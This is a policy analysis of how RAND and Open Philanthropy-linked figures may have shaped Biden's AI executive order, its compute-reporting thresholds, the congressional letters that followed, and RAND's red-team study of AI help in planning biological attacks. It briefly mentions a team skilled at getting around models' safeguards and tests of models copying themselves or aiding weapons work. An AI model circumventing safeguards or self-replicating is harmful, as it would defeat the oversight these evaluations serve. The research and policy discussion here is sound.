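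A second remedy is recusal, in which fellows stand aside from work that could benefit their funders. The objection is that an office has little use for an AI expert who cannot work on AI. Stretton answered in *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs* that the programmes exist to educate fellows, "not to provide free labor for congressional offices". That is a correct reading of the rules, but it doesn't help an office that took on a fellow because nobody else there understood AI. He acknowledged in the same testimony that fellows bring expertise to understaffed offices.

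A narrower recusal would answer most of the objection. A fellow whose sponsor depended on an Anthropic shareholder could work on deepfakes, government purchasing of AI or research budgets while a colleague handled licences for large models. POGO's experience suggests that such rules are workable. It ran a congressional fellowship in 2018 and 2019, required fellows to avoid issues that could benefit POGO, and limited its contact with them to matters such as pay and personnel. Some fellows had to sell assets or recuse themselves from particular work. Stretton reported no undue burden, although POGO campaigns for ethics rules and so has more reason than most groups to make them work.

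Recusal does not address a funder who wants to influence careers more than bills. Stretton also objected to funding fellows "to build relationships that can be exploited for advocacy purposes in the future", and proposed barring former fellows from lobbying their old offices for a year. This ban would not affect the Horizon alumni who became government staff.

Permanent experts on the public payroll would reduce the need for outside money. Stretton and Winters asked Congress for more funds to hire them, and Zwetsloot has agreed that government needs such staff. The obstacle is cost. POGO cites a Brookings Institution count that House offices lost 3,040 staff between 1979 and 2015, so a member with money for one more aide has many uses for it besides AI. Borrowing staff also has advantages over hiring them. Agency officials told GAO that it was quicker and often cheaper for a short project,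 and that researchers liked being able to return to a tenured post.

People who started on a sponsor's money would also still be eligible for permanent jobs. Reinke joined the Senate energy committee's staff after his fellowship. Brie Van Cleve also joined the staff, after working on the same energy bill while a national laboratory paid her salary.

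## RAND's proposals compared with the text of the order

In a letter on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, Senator Cruz claimed that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations in Jeff Alstott's Senate testimony. The claim is easy to check, but Cruz only cited the testimony and the order in a footnote and did not match them point by point.

### Alstott's six recommendations

In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) argued that the government needed to see every stage of a powerful model's development, from hardware to training and release. Four of his six recommendations concern AI, and the other two concern companies that make synthetic DNA. He included these companies because he feared that better AI and cheaper DNA would eventually let one person start a pandemic.

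The table pairs each recommendation with the nearest passage in the order. A "close" match means Biden adopted the main measure with similar force, and a "partial" match means he adopted a weaker or narrower version.

| Alstott's recommendation | Nearest passage in the order | Match |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Owners of large computing clusters (for example, over 10,000 advanced AI chips) must report them, secure them, and check who is running very large computations on them | 4.2(a)–(d): owners must report large clusters; Commerce must propose rules for cloud companies with foreign customers | Close |
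| 2. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must protect them from theft and leaks | 4.2(a): developers must tell the government what protections they have | Partial |
| 3. Independent assessors must check these models before, during and after training, and unsafe models could be held back | 4.1 and 4.2(a): federal testing guidelines and tools; developers must report test results | Partial |
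| 4. A "safe harbor" in which companies and agencies can share safety problems | 4.3(a): an advisory board on AI in critical infrastructure | None |
| 5. Sellers of synthetic DNA and of the machines that make it must check who their customers are | 4.4(b): a screening framework that includes customer checks, binding on federally funded research | Partial |
| 6. Synthetic DNA above a set length (for example, 50 base pairs) must be screened for danger | 4.4(b): standards for screening, in the same framework | Partial |

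The order leaves out parts of even the proposal it closely matches. It did not require cluster owners to have adequate cybersecurity, and its customer checks covered only foreigners, whereas Alstott wanted checks on anyone running a very large computation.

Alstott asked that companies be required to protect their models, but Biden's order required them to describe what protections they had. A company could comply by telling officials that its security was weak, and nothing in section 4.2 would have made it fix the problem.

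The order omitted more of the third recommendation than of the others, since it gave no agency the power to stop a model's release. Alstott had compared his proposed independent assessment to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, and said that the government could stop an unsafe model from going further until its developer had fixed it. He told Senator Maggie Hassan that officials could "give a green light or a red light", according to the transcript in the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023). This would in effect be licensing, although Alstott did not use the word.

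A safe harbour protects people from some legal penalty when they do something useful, in this case disclosing a safety problem. The order's advisory board could recommend ways to respond to incidents, but the order did not protect companies that disclosed flaws.

Biden's order told the White House science office to write a framework to "encourage" DNA sellers to screen orders. Federal agencies that fund life-science research then had to make their grantees buy from sellers that followed it. This gave sellers a strong commercial reason to comply, but the requirement did not cover private buyers using private money. The order sets no minimum length for the DNA that sellers should screen.

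Alstott argued for these measures more firmly in writing than in his answers at the hearing. He wrote that existing models could help terrorists and other non-state groups with biological attacks that would cause pandemics. When Hassan asked about the risk, Alstott said RAND was still measuring it by comparing teams that planned an attack with and without AI. RAND published the results in January 2024 and found no statistically significant difference between the two. Dewey Murdick, the director of CSET, told the same hearing that dangerous biological information was already very easy to find. He thought other measures, such as DNA screening, probably deserved higher priority, so the case for screening did not depend on Alstott's view of what chatbots could do in 2023.

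Several of the six recommendations contain more than one demand, and separating them gives a finer measure. There are about ten:

- Biden adopted two at roughly full strength, the reporting of clusters and federal work on a common DNA screening system.
- He adopted five in weaker form: checks on computing customers, model security, independent assessment, checks on DNA customers, and compulsory DNA screening.
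- Three are missing: cybersecurity at clusters, the power to hold back a model, and the safe harbour.

Another reader might divide the proposals differently, but Cruz's "all six" would still be hard to defend. He was right that the order covers most of the same subjects, but he left out that Biden mostly asked companies for information, while Alstott had wanted to restrict what they could do.

### What companies had to report

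Biden based the reporting requirements in section 4.2 on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president call on private industry to support national defence. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require two kinds of report.

One kind came from companies that were developing a potential dual-use foundation model or had shown that they intended to. According to the text from the White House, they had to report on three things:

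- current and planned training, including how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone with a copy can use to run the model, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm, and the steps taken to make it safer.

NIST was to write guidance on red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on a model's ability to help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, use software to influence real or virtual events, or copy itself.

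The order also required anyone who acquired, built or owned a large computing cluster, including individuals, to report its location and total computing power.

Commerce could set and revise the technical limits. Until it did, three thresholds applied:

- A general model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations. An operation is one step of arithmetic, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.
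- A model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, was covered above 10^23 operations, a thousandth as many.
- A cluster was covered if its theoretical maximum was 10^20 operations per second and it sat in one data centre with links faster than 100 gigabits per second.

A cluster exactly at its threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running at full capacity, would take 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations for a general model. Real clusters do not reach their theoretical maximum during training, and one that ran at 40% of it would need 29 days.

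The model and cluster thresholds applied separately. The owner of a cluster with a tenth of the threshold capacity would not have had to report it, but anyone who trained a model on that cluster at full capacity for 116 days would have used 10^26 operations and had to report the model. According to Alstott, 10^26 operations was several times more than anyone had used to train a model by September 2023, so this threshold was aimed at future models.

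The biological threshold covered much smaller developers than the general one. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of the time, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. A hundred of them at full capacity could reach the biological threshold of 10^23 operations in 11.6 days, and a well-funded start-up or university might have that many. Mike Levine's argument that such rules would spare start-ups and independent researchers therefore fits the general threshold better than the biological one.

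Reaching the order's threshold for reporting a cluster, 10^20 operations per second, would take about 100,000 H100 chips, or half as many if Commerce counted faster 8-bit arithmetic. Alstott had suggested requiring reports from owners of more than 10,000 advanced chips, and Matheny had suggested 1,000. The order therefore exempted many clusters that both men wanted reported.

The rules for cloud companies were based on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Commerce was to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report when a foreign customer trained a very large model that might be useful for cyberattacks. Foreign firms that resold American cloud services would have to verify their customers' identities and keep records such as payment details and internet addresses.

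### Matheny's recommendations and licensing

Matheny testified to the House Science Committee on 22 June 2023, three months before Alstott's hearing. Matheny (2023), in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, made five recommendations, which overlap less with the order:

| Matheny's recommendation | What section 4 of the order contains | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Fund ambitious research on testing AI, on AI agents that keep to a set of values, and on safety controls built into chips | Federal testing tools and test sites | Partial |
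| Offer prizes for safety research | No prizes | None |
| Ensure that developers assess risks before training and test models before release | Reports on the tests that developers run | Partial |
| Give NIST enough resources for its risk framework and international standards | More work for NIST, without a budget for it | Partial |
| Require reports on large clusters, training runs and models; use federal contracts to impose customer checks and security | Reports on clusters and models; checks on foreign cloud customers | Close |

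The most striking match, in the last row, is the threshold for reporting a training run. Matheny suggested 10^26 operations, and Biden adopted that number four months later. Matheny also suggested reports on trained models with more than 100 billion parameters, whereas the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model starts at "tens of billions".

Matheny wanted compulsory testing but did not call for licensing, either in his five recommendations or when members questioned him, according to the transcript in the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When Representative Brian Babin asked how to balance openness with security, Matheny recommended requiring tests before anyone published the largest models. He did not propose letting a regulator block a model after seeing the results.

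Matheny preferred to work through federal contracts. The government buys computing services from the large cloud companies, so it could require them to impose safety tests on all their customers. He compared this to the Common Rule, which protects research participants. An institution that accepts federal money may have to follow that rule even in studies the government does not fund. Section 4 of the order did not use this method for safety testing.

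Matheny's March 2023 testimony to a Senate committee, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, was more tentative. He advised officials to "consider creating a regulatory framework for AI" and to consider tracking where powerful computing hardware went and what people used it for. A regulatory framework could include licences, but he did not mention any.

The order did not go as far on licensing as Alstott had proposed or as Sam Altman wanted. Altman had made a licensing regime for powerful models the centrepiece of his Senate testimony in May, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. The omission of licensing, the strongest barrier to competition on offer, counts against critics' fear that the order was meant to protect leading developers.

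The reporting requirements were closer to the registration system favored by Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat at Matheny's hearing. She said registration would let the government oversee companies and prevent harm, but she thought Congress often knew too little to design a licensing system and might make mistakes. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI ethics researcher, answered that heavy licensing would stop students from experimenting. An official could have written something like section 4.2 by following Lofgren's remarks and ignoring RAND's proposals.

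### Other sources of the same ideas

Several of Alstott's proposals were already White House policy in voluntary form. In July 2023, two months before he testified, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the administration that they would test models before release, protect unreleased weights and share information about risks with one another and the government. Those promises included much of what he proposed in his second, third and fourth recommendations. Senator Richard Blumenthal welcomed the promises but called them unspecific and unenforceable, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here*. Requiring reports on security and testing was an obvious next step for officials who had negotiated the promises and then heard that complaint.

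In July 2023 another think tank, the Center for a New American Security, had proposed all three parts of Alstott's first recommendation: tracking data centres that could produce the most advanced models, setting minimum cybersecurity standards for them, and checking the identity of users of large amounts of computing power (CNAS, 2023). Biden left out the cybersecurity part. Academics were working on similar ideas, and in March 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit had published a scheme for monitoring large training runs through the chips they used.

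These examples weaken the case that the ideas came from RAND. They are weaker evidence that Open Philanthropy had no part in spreading the ideas, because it had also given grants to CNAS. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser published twelve tentative ideas for US AI policy. They included tracking advanced chips, licensing large clusters and advanced models, requiring security and testing, and creating a narrow safe harbour from antitrust law to let companies work together on safety. These ideas overlap with all four of Alstott's recommendations on AI.

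Muehlhauser's list is the best public evidence that RAND's proposals resembled its funder's. It is also evidence against the stronger claim, made in one retelling of Politico's story, that the order nearly duplicated the funder's priorities, because Biden adopted neither the licences nor the safe harbour on the list.

Some provisions originated inside government. The rules for cloud companies extended Executive Order 13984, which Donald Trump signed on 19 January 2021 to deal with foreign hackers who used American cloud services. Biden also built on NIST's risk management framework and told officials to use existing government guidance on DNA screening where appropriate.

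Senator Mitt Romney had heard several of the ideas before Alstott spoke. Opening the September hearing, he mentioned proposals to have experts test new models during a trial period and to track who made powerful chips and where they went. He said these came from earlier discussions and briefings, and that he did not know whether tracking was realistic.

### What the similarities can show

The shared figure of 10^26 looks like the strongest sign of RAND's influence, since a number is easier to trace than a general idea. But someone who wanted a threshold just above the largest existing models, and who counted in powers of ten, would probably have chosen the same figure without RAND's help.

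*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements* is an unsigned, undated proposal on Google Docs that cites work from April 2023. It uses a threshold of 10^27 "bit operations", which its writer placed just beyond the most advanced models of the time. If this unit counts the bits in each number, as American chip export rules have done, the threshold equals about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations in 16-bit arithmetic. It therefore seems close to RAND's figure, though expressed in a different unit.

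The same document also shows that matching details can easily mislead. The writer suggested thresholds of 1,000 chips and 100 billion parameters and compared a funding condition to the Common Rule. Matheny used all three in June, but one may have read the other, or both may have talked to the same people, so we can't tell from the resemblance who wrote the document. The writer also proposed using a section of the Defense Production Act to make companies report on AI hardware and perhaps on training, and called this a "novel, though credible" use of the law. Biden later used the Act for both, but any government lawyer looking for an existing power to demand information from industry could have found the same section.

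The law may also explain why Biden's version was weaker than Alstott's. A power to collect information supports a duty to report, but is a much weaker basis for stopping a company from releasing a product. RAND could have drafted section 4.2 with that limit in mind, or White House lawyers could have weakened a stronger draft.

Matheny told senators in March that AI hardware should count as critical infrastructure, and Biden cited the protection of critical infrastructure when he invoked the Defense Production Act in October. The shared phrase doesn't show that RAND influenced the order, because the Act's own definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure.

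It is unclear whether the ideas moved from RAND to the White House or the other way. Alstott testified before Biden signed the order, which suggests they came from RAND, but officials had probably been drafting it for some time, and RAND staff had reportedly sent them written drafts. If Alstott already knew what the White House was considering, his testimony may have reflected the order as much as shaped it. He had also worked at the White House, so he and the officials could have formed the same views together before he joined RAND.

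Details that nobody at RAND had published would be better clues to RAND's role. Neither man's testimony contains the 10^23 threshold for biological models, the 10^20 threshold for clusters or the 100-gigabit network speed. Their absence proves little, since RAND could have proposed them in private. A dated RAND draft with those numbers, sent before they appeared in a White House draft, would be strong evidence that RAND supplied them.

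### A stronger test of a donor's influence

Economists have studied a similar problem with much more data. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2018; final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2021) examined whether companies use charitable grants to win support from nonprofits that appear independent.

The researchers used federal rulemaking records from 2003 to 2016. When an agency proposes a rule, companies and nonprofits can send it written comments, and the agency discusses them when it publishes the final rule. This let the researchers compare what a company, a nonprofit and the agency wrote about the same rule. They combined these texts with data on grants from companies' charitable foundations.

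They found that soon after receiving a grant, a nonprofit became more likely to comment on rules its donor had also commented on. Its comments were also closer in content to the donor's than other nonprofits' comments were. The researchers checked that the similarity did not come from grantees using the same words to express the opposite opinion. They also found that an agency's discussion of the final rule was more similar to a company's comments when the company's recent grantees had commented too.

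This design is stronger than a comparison of two documents because it takes timing into account. A bank and a housing charity may always care about the same rules, whether or not the bank gives the charity money. But if the charity starts commenting on those rules soon after a grant, their shared interests cannot explain the change.

Bertrand and colleagues concluded that companies use grants strategically to induce favourable comments. Their results fit that explanation, but the grants were not assigned at random. A company might give money to a charity because it noticed that the charity was about to take up an issue. The grant would then support a view the charity already held, which is a milder form of influence. An agency can also discuss a company's argument at length and reject it, so similar language in the final document does not prove that the company got its way.

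Applying the method to RAND would be difficult. Biden did not publish a draft of the order for comment, so there is no public file of submissions to compare. Open Philanthropy also differs from a company in the study because it had no products that the rule would regulate, although its main donor owned part of Anthropic. A researcher would need at least four sets of documents:

- Open Philanthropy's statements on AI policy, with dates;
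- policy papers and testimony from its grantees, before and after their first grants;
- the same material from similar think tanks that it did not fund;
- successive drafts of the order, or an agency rule with public comments.

Commerce proposed a rule on AI reporting in September 2024, and the comments it invited would supply part of the last set. But the study covered fourteen years of rules, and someone comparing only one order and a few think tanks could easily mistake coincidence for influence.

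In the first of his two 2023 statements on the subject, in March, Matheny suggested tracking AI hardware. This was a month before the published date of Open Philanthropy's first AI gift to RAND during his tenure. By the second, in June, he had added numerical thresholds and a duty to report. The basic idea therefore came before that gift, which counts against the theory that the money bought it. This is weak evidence, however, because Good Ventures' tax return leaves open the possibility that RAND received some money earlier, and Matheny had also led CSET, which Open Philanthropy also funded. He could also have added the details between March and June simply because Congress had become much more interested in AI.

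### The reporting requirements after the order

The White House announced in late January 2024 that Commerce had used its reporting power under the Defense Production Act to compel reports from developers of the most powerful systems. That September, the department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports, but it had not issued a final version when Trump revoked the order.

The duties in section 4.2 lost their basis when the order ended. AGORA's policy database marks the order as "now defunct" (AGORA). Trump did not repeal the Defense Production Act, so a president could demand similar reports again while the relevant powers remain in force. Congress has to renew most of them periodically.

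After the revocation, the federal government relied on companies' cooperation. In November 2025, CNAS (2025) described the arrangements for AI laboratories and the government to share information as voluntary commitments and judged them insufficient. It warned that technical expertise was concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government was trying to catch up. Officials can learn much from voluntary sharing, but a company can withhold an embarrassing test result or stop taking part.

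In late 2026, no developer has to report to the government under section 4.2, however large its model. AI companies still have to obey export controls on advanced chips and the consumer protection and civil rights laws that applied before Biden's order. Those laws do not require a company to report a training run just because it passes 10^26 operations.

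## Congressional letters and released documents

Between December 2023 and November 2024, members of Congress sent at least seven letters about outside influence on AI policy. The members took much of their evidence from news stories, and any answers they received have mostly stayed private. The best record of who paid a White House adviser came from a Freedom of Information Act request that a newspaper reported on in 2026.

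### The House letter to NIST

On 14 December 2023 six members of the House Science Committee, led by Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman, and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, wrote to Laurie Locascio, the director of the federal standards agency, NIST. NIST was setting up an AI Safety Institute to carry out work Biden had assigned in his executive order, and the institute was going to pay outside researchers to study AI safety. The members were worried about how it would choose the researchers and whether the public would know.

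The lawmakers also criticized the research itself. According to Representative Foushee's office, they wrote that findings in the field were "often self-referential" and that researchers disagreed even about definitions. They thought good tests for successive generations of language models could take years to develop, and they did not want NIST to rush. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* lists some of the research they wanted NIST to avoid funding, such as studies that used invalid tests or that companies kept secret. They asked for a staff briefing on the grant process and the use of the money. Such briefings are private, so NIST could have answered fully without leaving a public record.

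The members named RAND only in a footnote to the letter. There they cited a preliminary RAND paper on whether AI could help someone plan a biological attack, as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review.

Some reporters put much more emphasis on RAND's place in the letter. VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger*, which drew on Politico's reporting, said in February 2024 that the lawmakers were "particularly concerned" about a planned research partnership between NIST and RAND. The passages it quoted from the letter do not mention RAND, and neither do the members' press release and Nextgov's report. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) acknowledged that the letter's text did not name RAND but took the footnote as proof that RAND was the target. The members may well have had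 RAND in mind, since they chose its paper out of many they could have cited, but the news of a planned partnership came from the press.

### Whether NIST paid RAND

NIST probably did not make the award, although the public lists do not prove this. RAND is not among the eleven recipients in NIST's *Measurement Science and Engineering (MSE) Research Grant Programs FY24 Financial Assistance Awards*, who received about $1.6 million in total. It is also not among the eight in NIST's list for the following year.

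However, those lists are incomplete. In 2024 NIST announced a $6 million grant to Carnegie Mellon University, through the same grant programme, for a centre that would develop ways to test AI systems and build them safely. The only Carnegie Mellon entry on either list is $100,000 for a device that produces pairs of photons. The lists could also omit a grant to RAND, and NIST could have hired RAND under a contract. Federal spending records would show any such grant or contract.

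The AI Safety Institute had little money to give out when the members wrote. Senators requested $10 million for it in January 2024. The next month, the AI ethics researcher Rumman Chowdhury told VentureBeat that Biden had created an "unfunded mandate" and that, as far as she knew, NIST had not received any money.

The Carnegie Mellon grant at least resembles what the members wanted. NIST had invited applications to the programme that March in a public notice, *Measurement Science and Engineering (MSE) Research Grant Programs* (2024). It is hard to credit the letter for the notice, because the programme also pays for research on fingerprints and 3D printing, and NIST may have planned the notice anyway.

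### RAND's study of biological attacks

RAND had promoted the preliminary paper in its newsletter on 17 October 2023, under the headline *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* The paper mainly described a method. The researchers had not yet compared people who used AI with people who did not, so they could not say whether AI made an attack more likely to succeed. The members were therefore right that the paper was weak evidence of danger. DailyAI, however, presented it as a finding that AI could help plan and carry out an attack.

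The comparison appeared in January 2024 in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Teams of three played attackers in four scenarios, including a doomsday cult that wanted a global catastrophe and a private military company helping prepare for a client's war. Three teams worked on each scenario. One had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two unnamed AI models from the summer of 2023. The researchers assigned the teams at random, and each team had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person, to write a plan.

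Four experts in biology and four in security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). After giving provisional scores, they met for two days to debate their disagreements and then scored the plans again. The researchers multiplied the biological and operational scores and took the square root. A plan that scored 9 for operations and 1 for biology would get 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5.

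| Teams | Plans | Average score | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 | – | – |
| Internet and model A | 4 | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and model B | 4 | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Both AI groups together | 8 | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The teams with AI did slightly worse on average. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this big about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). No plan was good enough for a real attacker to use.

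The published scores give a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better. A large improvement is therefore unlikely, at least for teams like these, but twelve plans are too few to rule out a modest effect. Mouton and colleagues thought that differences between the people on each team probably mattered much more than access to AI.

The results from three extra teams, all with AI, support the same conclusion. Two teams had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last among the fifteen. The third team was skilled at getting around models' safeguards and wrote the best plan. Its members had not relied on the model for the main parts, so their success seems to have come from reading scientific papers carefully. Only four experts scored that plan, and they did not hold the meeting that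 lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

The teams' comments help explain the result. Model A refused many detailed questions, and one team said it had gone back to Google. Model B answered more readily but made mistakes, so its users had to spend time checking its answers. RAND's researchers compared one team's comment with a remark that Deborah Raji, one of the critics in Bordelon's October story, had made to Politico about how easily people could find such information online. The researchers agreed with her about the models of 2023.

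Walsh (2024) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that RAND may have overstated its result by concluding that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack. The teams had only written plans, and an attacker would also have to do laboratory work. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged this limit in their report and expected the laboratory stage to be harder than planning. A model that was useless for planning might still help someone whose experiment had failed.

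The final report went through more review than the House members' complaint might suggest, but it was not the independent review that a journal arranges. RAND thanked three specialists for peer reviews and a Georgetown terrorism scholar for detailed comments. One of the four worked at RAND, and two others were adjuncts there. All four missed an arithmetic error in the report, which gives 36 biological attacks out of 209,706 terrorist attacks as 0.0001% instead of about 0.017%.

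### Whether the result suited RAND's funder

In December 2023, DailyAI accused RAND of "unsubtle AI fearmongering" over the preliminary paper and told readers to follow the money to Open Philanthropy. The January report suggests that the funding did not determine the findings, because its result weakened one of the main arguments for regulating advanced models. The result was also in tension with the written testimony of Jeff Alstott, who oversaw the group of projects that included the study. Alstott wrote that existing models could already help terrorists.

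RAND had already described the experiment in public, so it would have been awkward to withhold the result. The researchers also recommended monitoring future models and running larger tests, which a funder worried about AI would welcome. Still, a research institute that wanted to please such a funder could have chosen a vaguer headline than "no statistically significant difference".

Some effective altruists helped to spread the finding. One, who had shared earlier claims about the danger in the movement's monthly newsletter, thought it important to publicize the negative result and did so in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*. Open Philanthropy continued to give after the report, making its $6 million gift to Alstott's centre seven months later, in August 2024. Its page on the gift mentions further support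 in July.

It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy paid for the study. RAND attributed the funding to "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations" and named no donor, although on the same pages it described its commitment to disclosing who funds its published research. The gifts Jason Matheny could spend at his discretion are an obvious possible source, and the researchers thanked him for stressing the importance of work on AI and biological risks.

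RAND has since published more worrying findings. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) put questions to three 2024 models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. They concluded that all three gave accurate guidance on producing live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and that models could already guide motivated people towards biological weapons. RAND published the paper on 31 December 2025, six months after Brent and McKelvey posted the first version online.

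They also disputed an assumption behind many reassuring studies, that would-be attackers lack practical skills that no written text can teach. As a counterexample, they cited a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complicated chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They argued that language models can put into words much of what such a person needs to know.

The two studies do not directly contradict each other. Mouton and colleagues compared people with and without AI, whereas Brent and McKelvey examined the quality of the models' answers. The later paper is better evidence that the advice was sound than that it gave people an advantage over other sources. The models in the later paper were also about a year newer, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

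In June 2026, Lee, Worland and colleagues tested seven AI agents on specialized biological software in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* The agents could choose tools and begin to operate them, which the researchers thought could lower the expertise an attacker needed. They called for targeted tests of whether agents could also design things with such tools. RAND's more recent publications are therefore closer to Open Philanthropy's concerns than the 2024 report was. That could reflect the funder's preferences, but improving models would produce the same change, and RAND's findings changed as the technology advanced.

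### Cruz's letters to four agencies

On 1 July 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to the Department of Commerce, the Department of Transportation, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to ask about staff borrowed under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA). He suspected that the agencies had used people on outside payrolls to carry out Biden's order.

The letters to NSF and the FTC are almost identical. Cruz asked each agency for a list of everyone working there under the act or a similar programme, with their titles, offices, duties and written agreements. He also asked how many people it had hired for AI work since October 2023, and how many existing employees had taken on such work. The agencies had until 15 July to reply.

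In April 2024 the White House announced that agencies had finished every task due within 180 days of the order, but had hired only 150 people into AI jobs. Cruz cited these figures and asked who had done the rest of the work, suggesting that it might have been borrowed staff. The question was reasonable, but the figures were weak evidence for his suggestion. He had himself written that agencies could have paused other projects or given existing employees more to do, and either would explain the figures without any outside money.

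The question about needing outside help to meet deadlines made even less sense for the FTC, because Biden had only encouraged independent agencies to take part and had set them no deadlines. Cruz conceded this in a footnote to his letter.

According to the NSF letter, the agency had asked Congress for money to help support 1,630 IPA positions, without saying where the people came from or what they worked on. Cruz had good reason to ask about this, since Congress was paying. But the figure is not evidence of 1,630 AI advisers, because agencies have long used the act mainly to borrow university staff, and most NSF grants have nothing to do with AI.

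Cruz's most serious charge was that Moskovitz was paying fellows at the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the Department of Commerce. He relied on a March 2024 article in the New York Post for this charge, and of the three bodies he wrote only to Commerce. His committee oversees Commerce, NSF, the FTC and Transportation but not the National Security Council or the Department of Defense, so he could not test most of the claim through his inquiry.

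Cruz then concluded that "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy from inside the government, and he repeated the charge in a press release, *Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin. Officials*. His examples were Eric Schmidt and Dustin Moskovitz, two rich men with investments in AI. Their money may raise a conflict of interest, but the act does not allow a company to lend an employee to an agency. He also named two officials who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but did not claim that either company still paid them.

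His requests were more useful than his evidence, because the written agreements he asked for would show who employed each borrowed worker and whether the government had repaid the salary.

Cruz wrote that NSF and the FTC had not answered earlier approaches from committee staff. As a member of the minority party, he could not issue a subpoena on his own. Axios wrote that a Republican victory in that November's Senate elections could lead to a lengthy investigation. The Republicans won, and Cruz became chairman in January 2025, but the administration he had been questioning left office the same month. An April 2026 Washington Examiner article described his letters but mentioned no replies from the agencies, and Cruz's office did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

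### Cruz's letter to RAND

Cruz wrote to Matheny on 13 September 2024, less than eight weeks before the presidential election. He discussed the AI order alongside what he called the administration's censorship of social media, and gave RAND two weeks to reply.

He asked Matheny to explain RAND's part in drafting the order and to name everyone at RAND who had worked on it or advised the government about it. He also asked for the names of former federal employees RAND had hired since Biden signed the order, and of anyone whose work at RAND another organization had paid for since January 2021, a group that would have included Horizon fellows. Finally, he asked for a list of RAND's federal grants and contracts on AI or misinformation.

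The sources Cruz gave for the main claims in his July and September letters are a mixture of journalism and public records:

| Cruz's claim | Source he cited |
|---|---|
| Moskovitz paid the salaries of fellows at three federal bodies | New York Post, March 2024 |
| Agencies had hired only 150 people for AI work | White House announcement and task force report, April 2024 |
| RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts | Politico, December 2023, and a RAND question-and-answer page |
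| Matheny admitted RAND's help before Biden signed the order | Politico, December 2023 |
| Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million | Politico, December 2023, and the funder's grant pages |
| Open Philanthropy was the AI companies' "charitable arm" | Politico, February 2024 |
| Matheny sat on Horizon's board | Horizon's website |
| Matheny sat on Anthropic's trust | Anthropic announcement, September 2023 |
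| The Department of Homeland Security paid RAND for research on misinformation | Federal contract records |

Cruz relied on Politico's December story for what happened between RAND and the White House. He cited it for the drafts, for Matheny's admission and for the spokesperson's reply. Because his three accounts of these events share one source, they do not confirm one another, and his letter is not independent support for Politico's reporting on these events.

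Cruz added some verifiable facts. Matheny's seat on Horizon's board is relevant to the dispute because it connected the head of one Open Philanthropy grantee to another grantee that had placed fellows at his institute. The contract records show that Homeland Security hired RAND for misinformation research in 2021 and 2022, before anyone drafted the AI order, but they don't help establish who wrote section 4.

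Cruz mistakenly claimed in the letter that Matheny still sat on Anthropic's trust, from which Matheny had resigned nine months earlier. The Senate Commerce Committee copy of the letter shows that someone checked Horizon's website on the day Cruz sent it, but for the trust he relied on an announcement almost exactly a year old.

RAND's spokespeople came closest to a public answer when they told reporters that staff had provided analysis and expertise. Their quoted statements do not include the list of names that Cruz asked for, which would have let an investigator ask each person what they had sent to the White House and who had requested it.

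### The request for a foreign-agent inquiry

In November 2024 Cruz asked Attorney General Merrick Garland to investigate whether foreign organizations had broken the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) while trying to shape US policy on AI. FARA requires people who do political work in the United States on behalf of a foreign government, organization or individual to register with the Department of Justice.

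His main example was the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* quotes him pointing out that the Centre's director lived in Britain and that its American branch had only a "virtual office". The Centre had commented on federal AI policies and spoken at a Senate forum, and its staff had lobbied policymakers in Washington. That week it was holding a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute.

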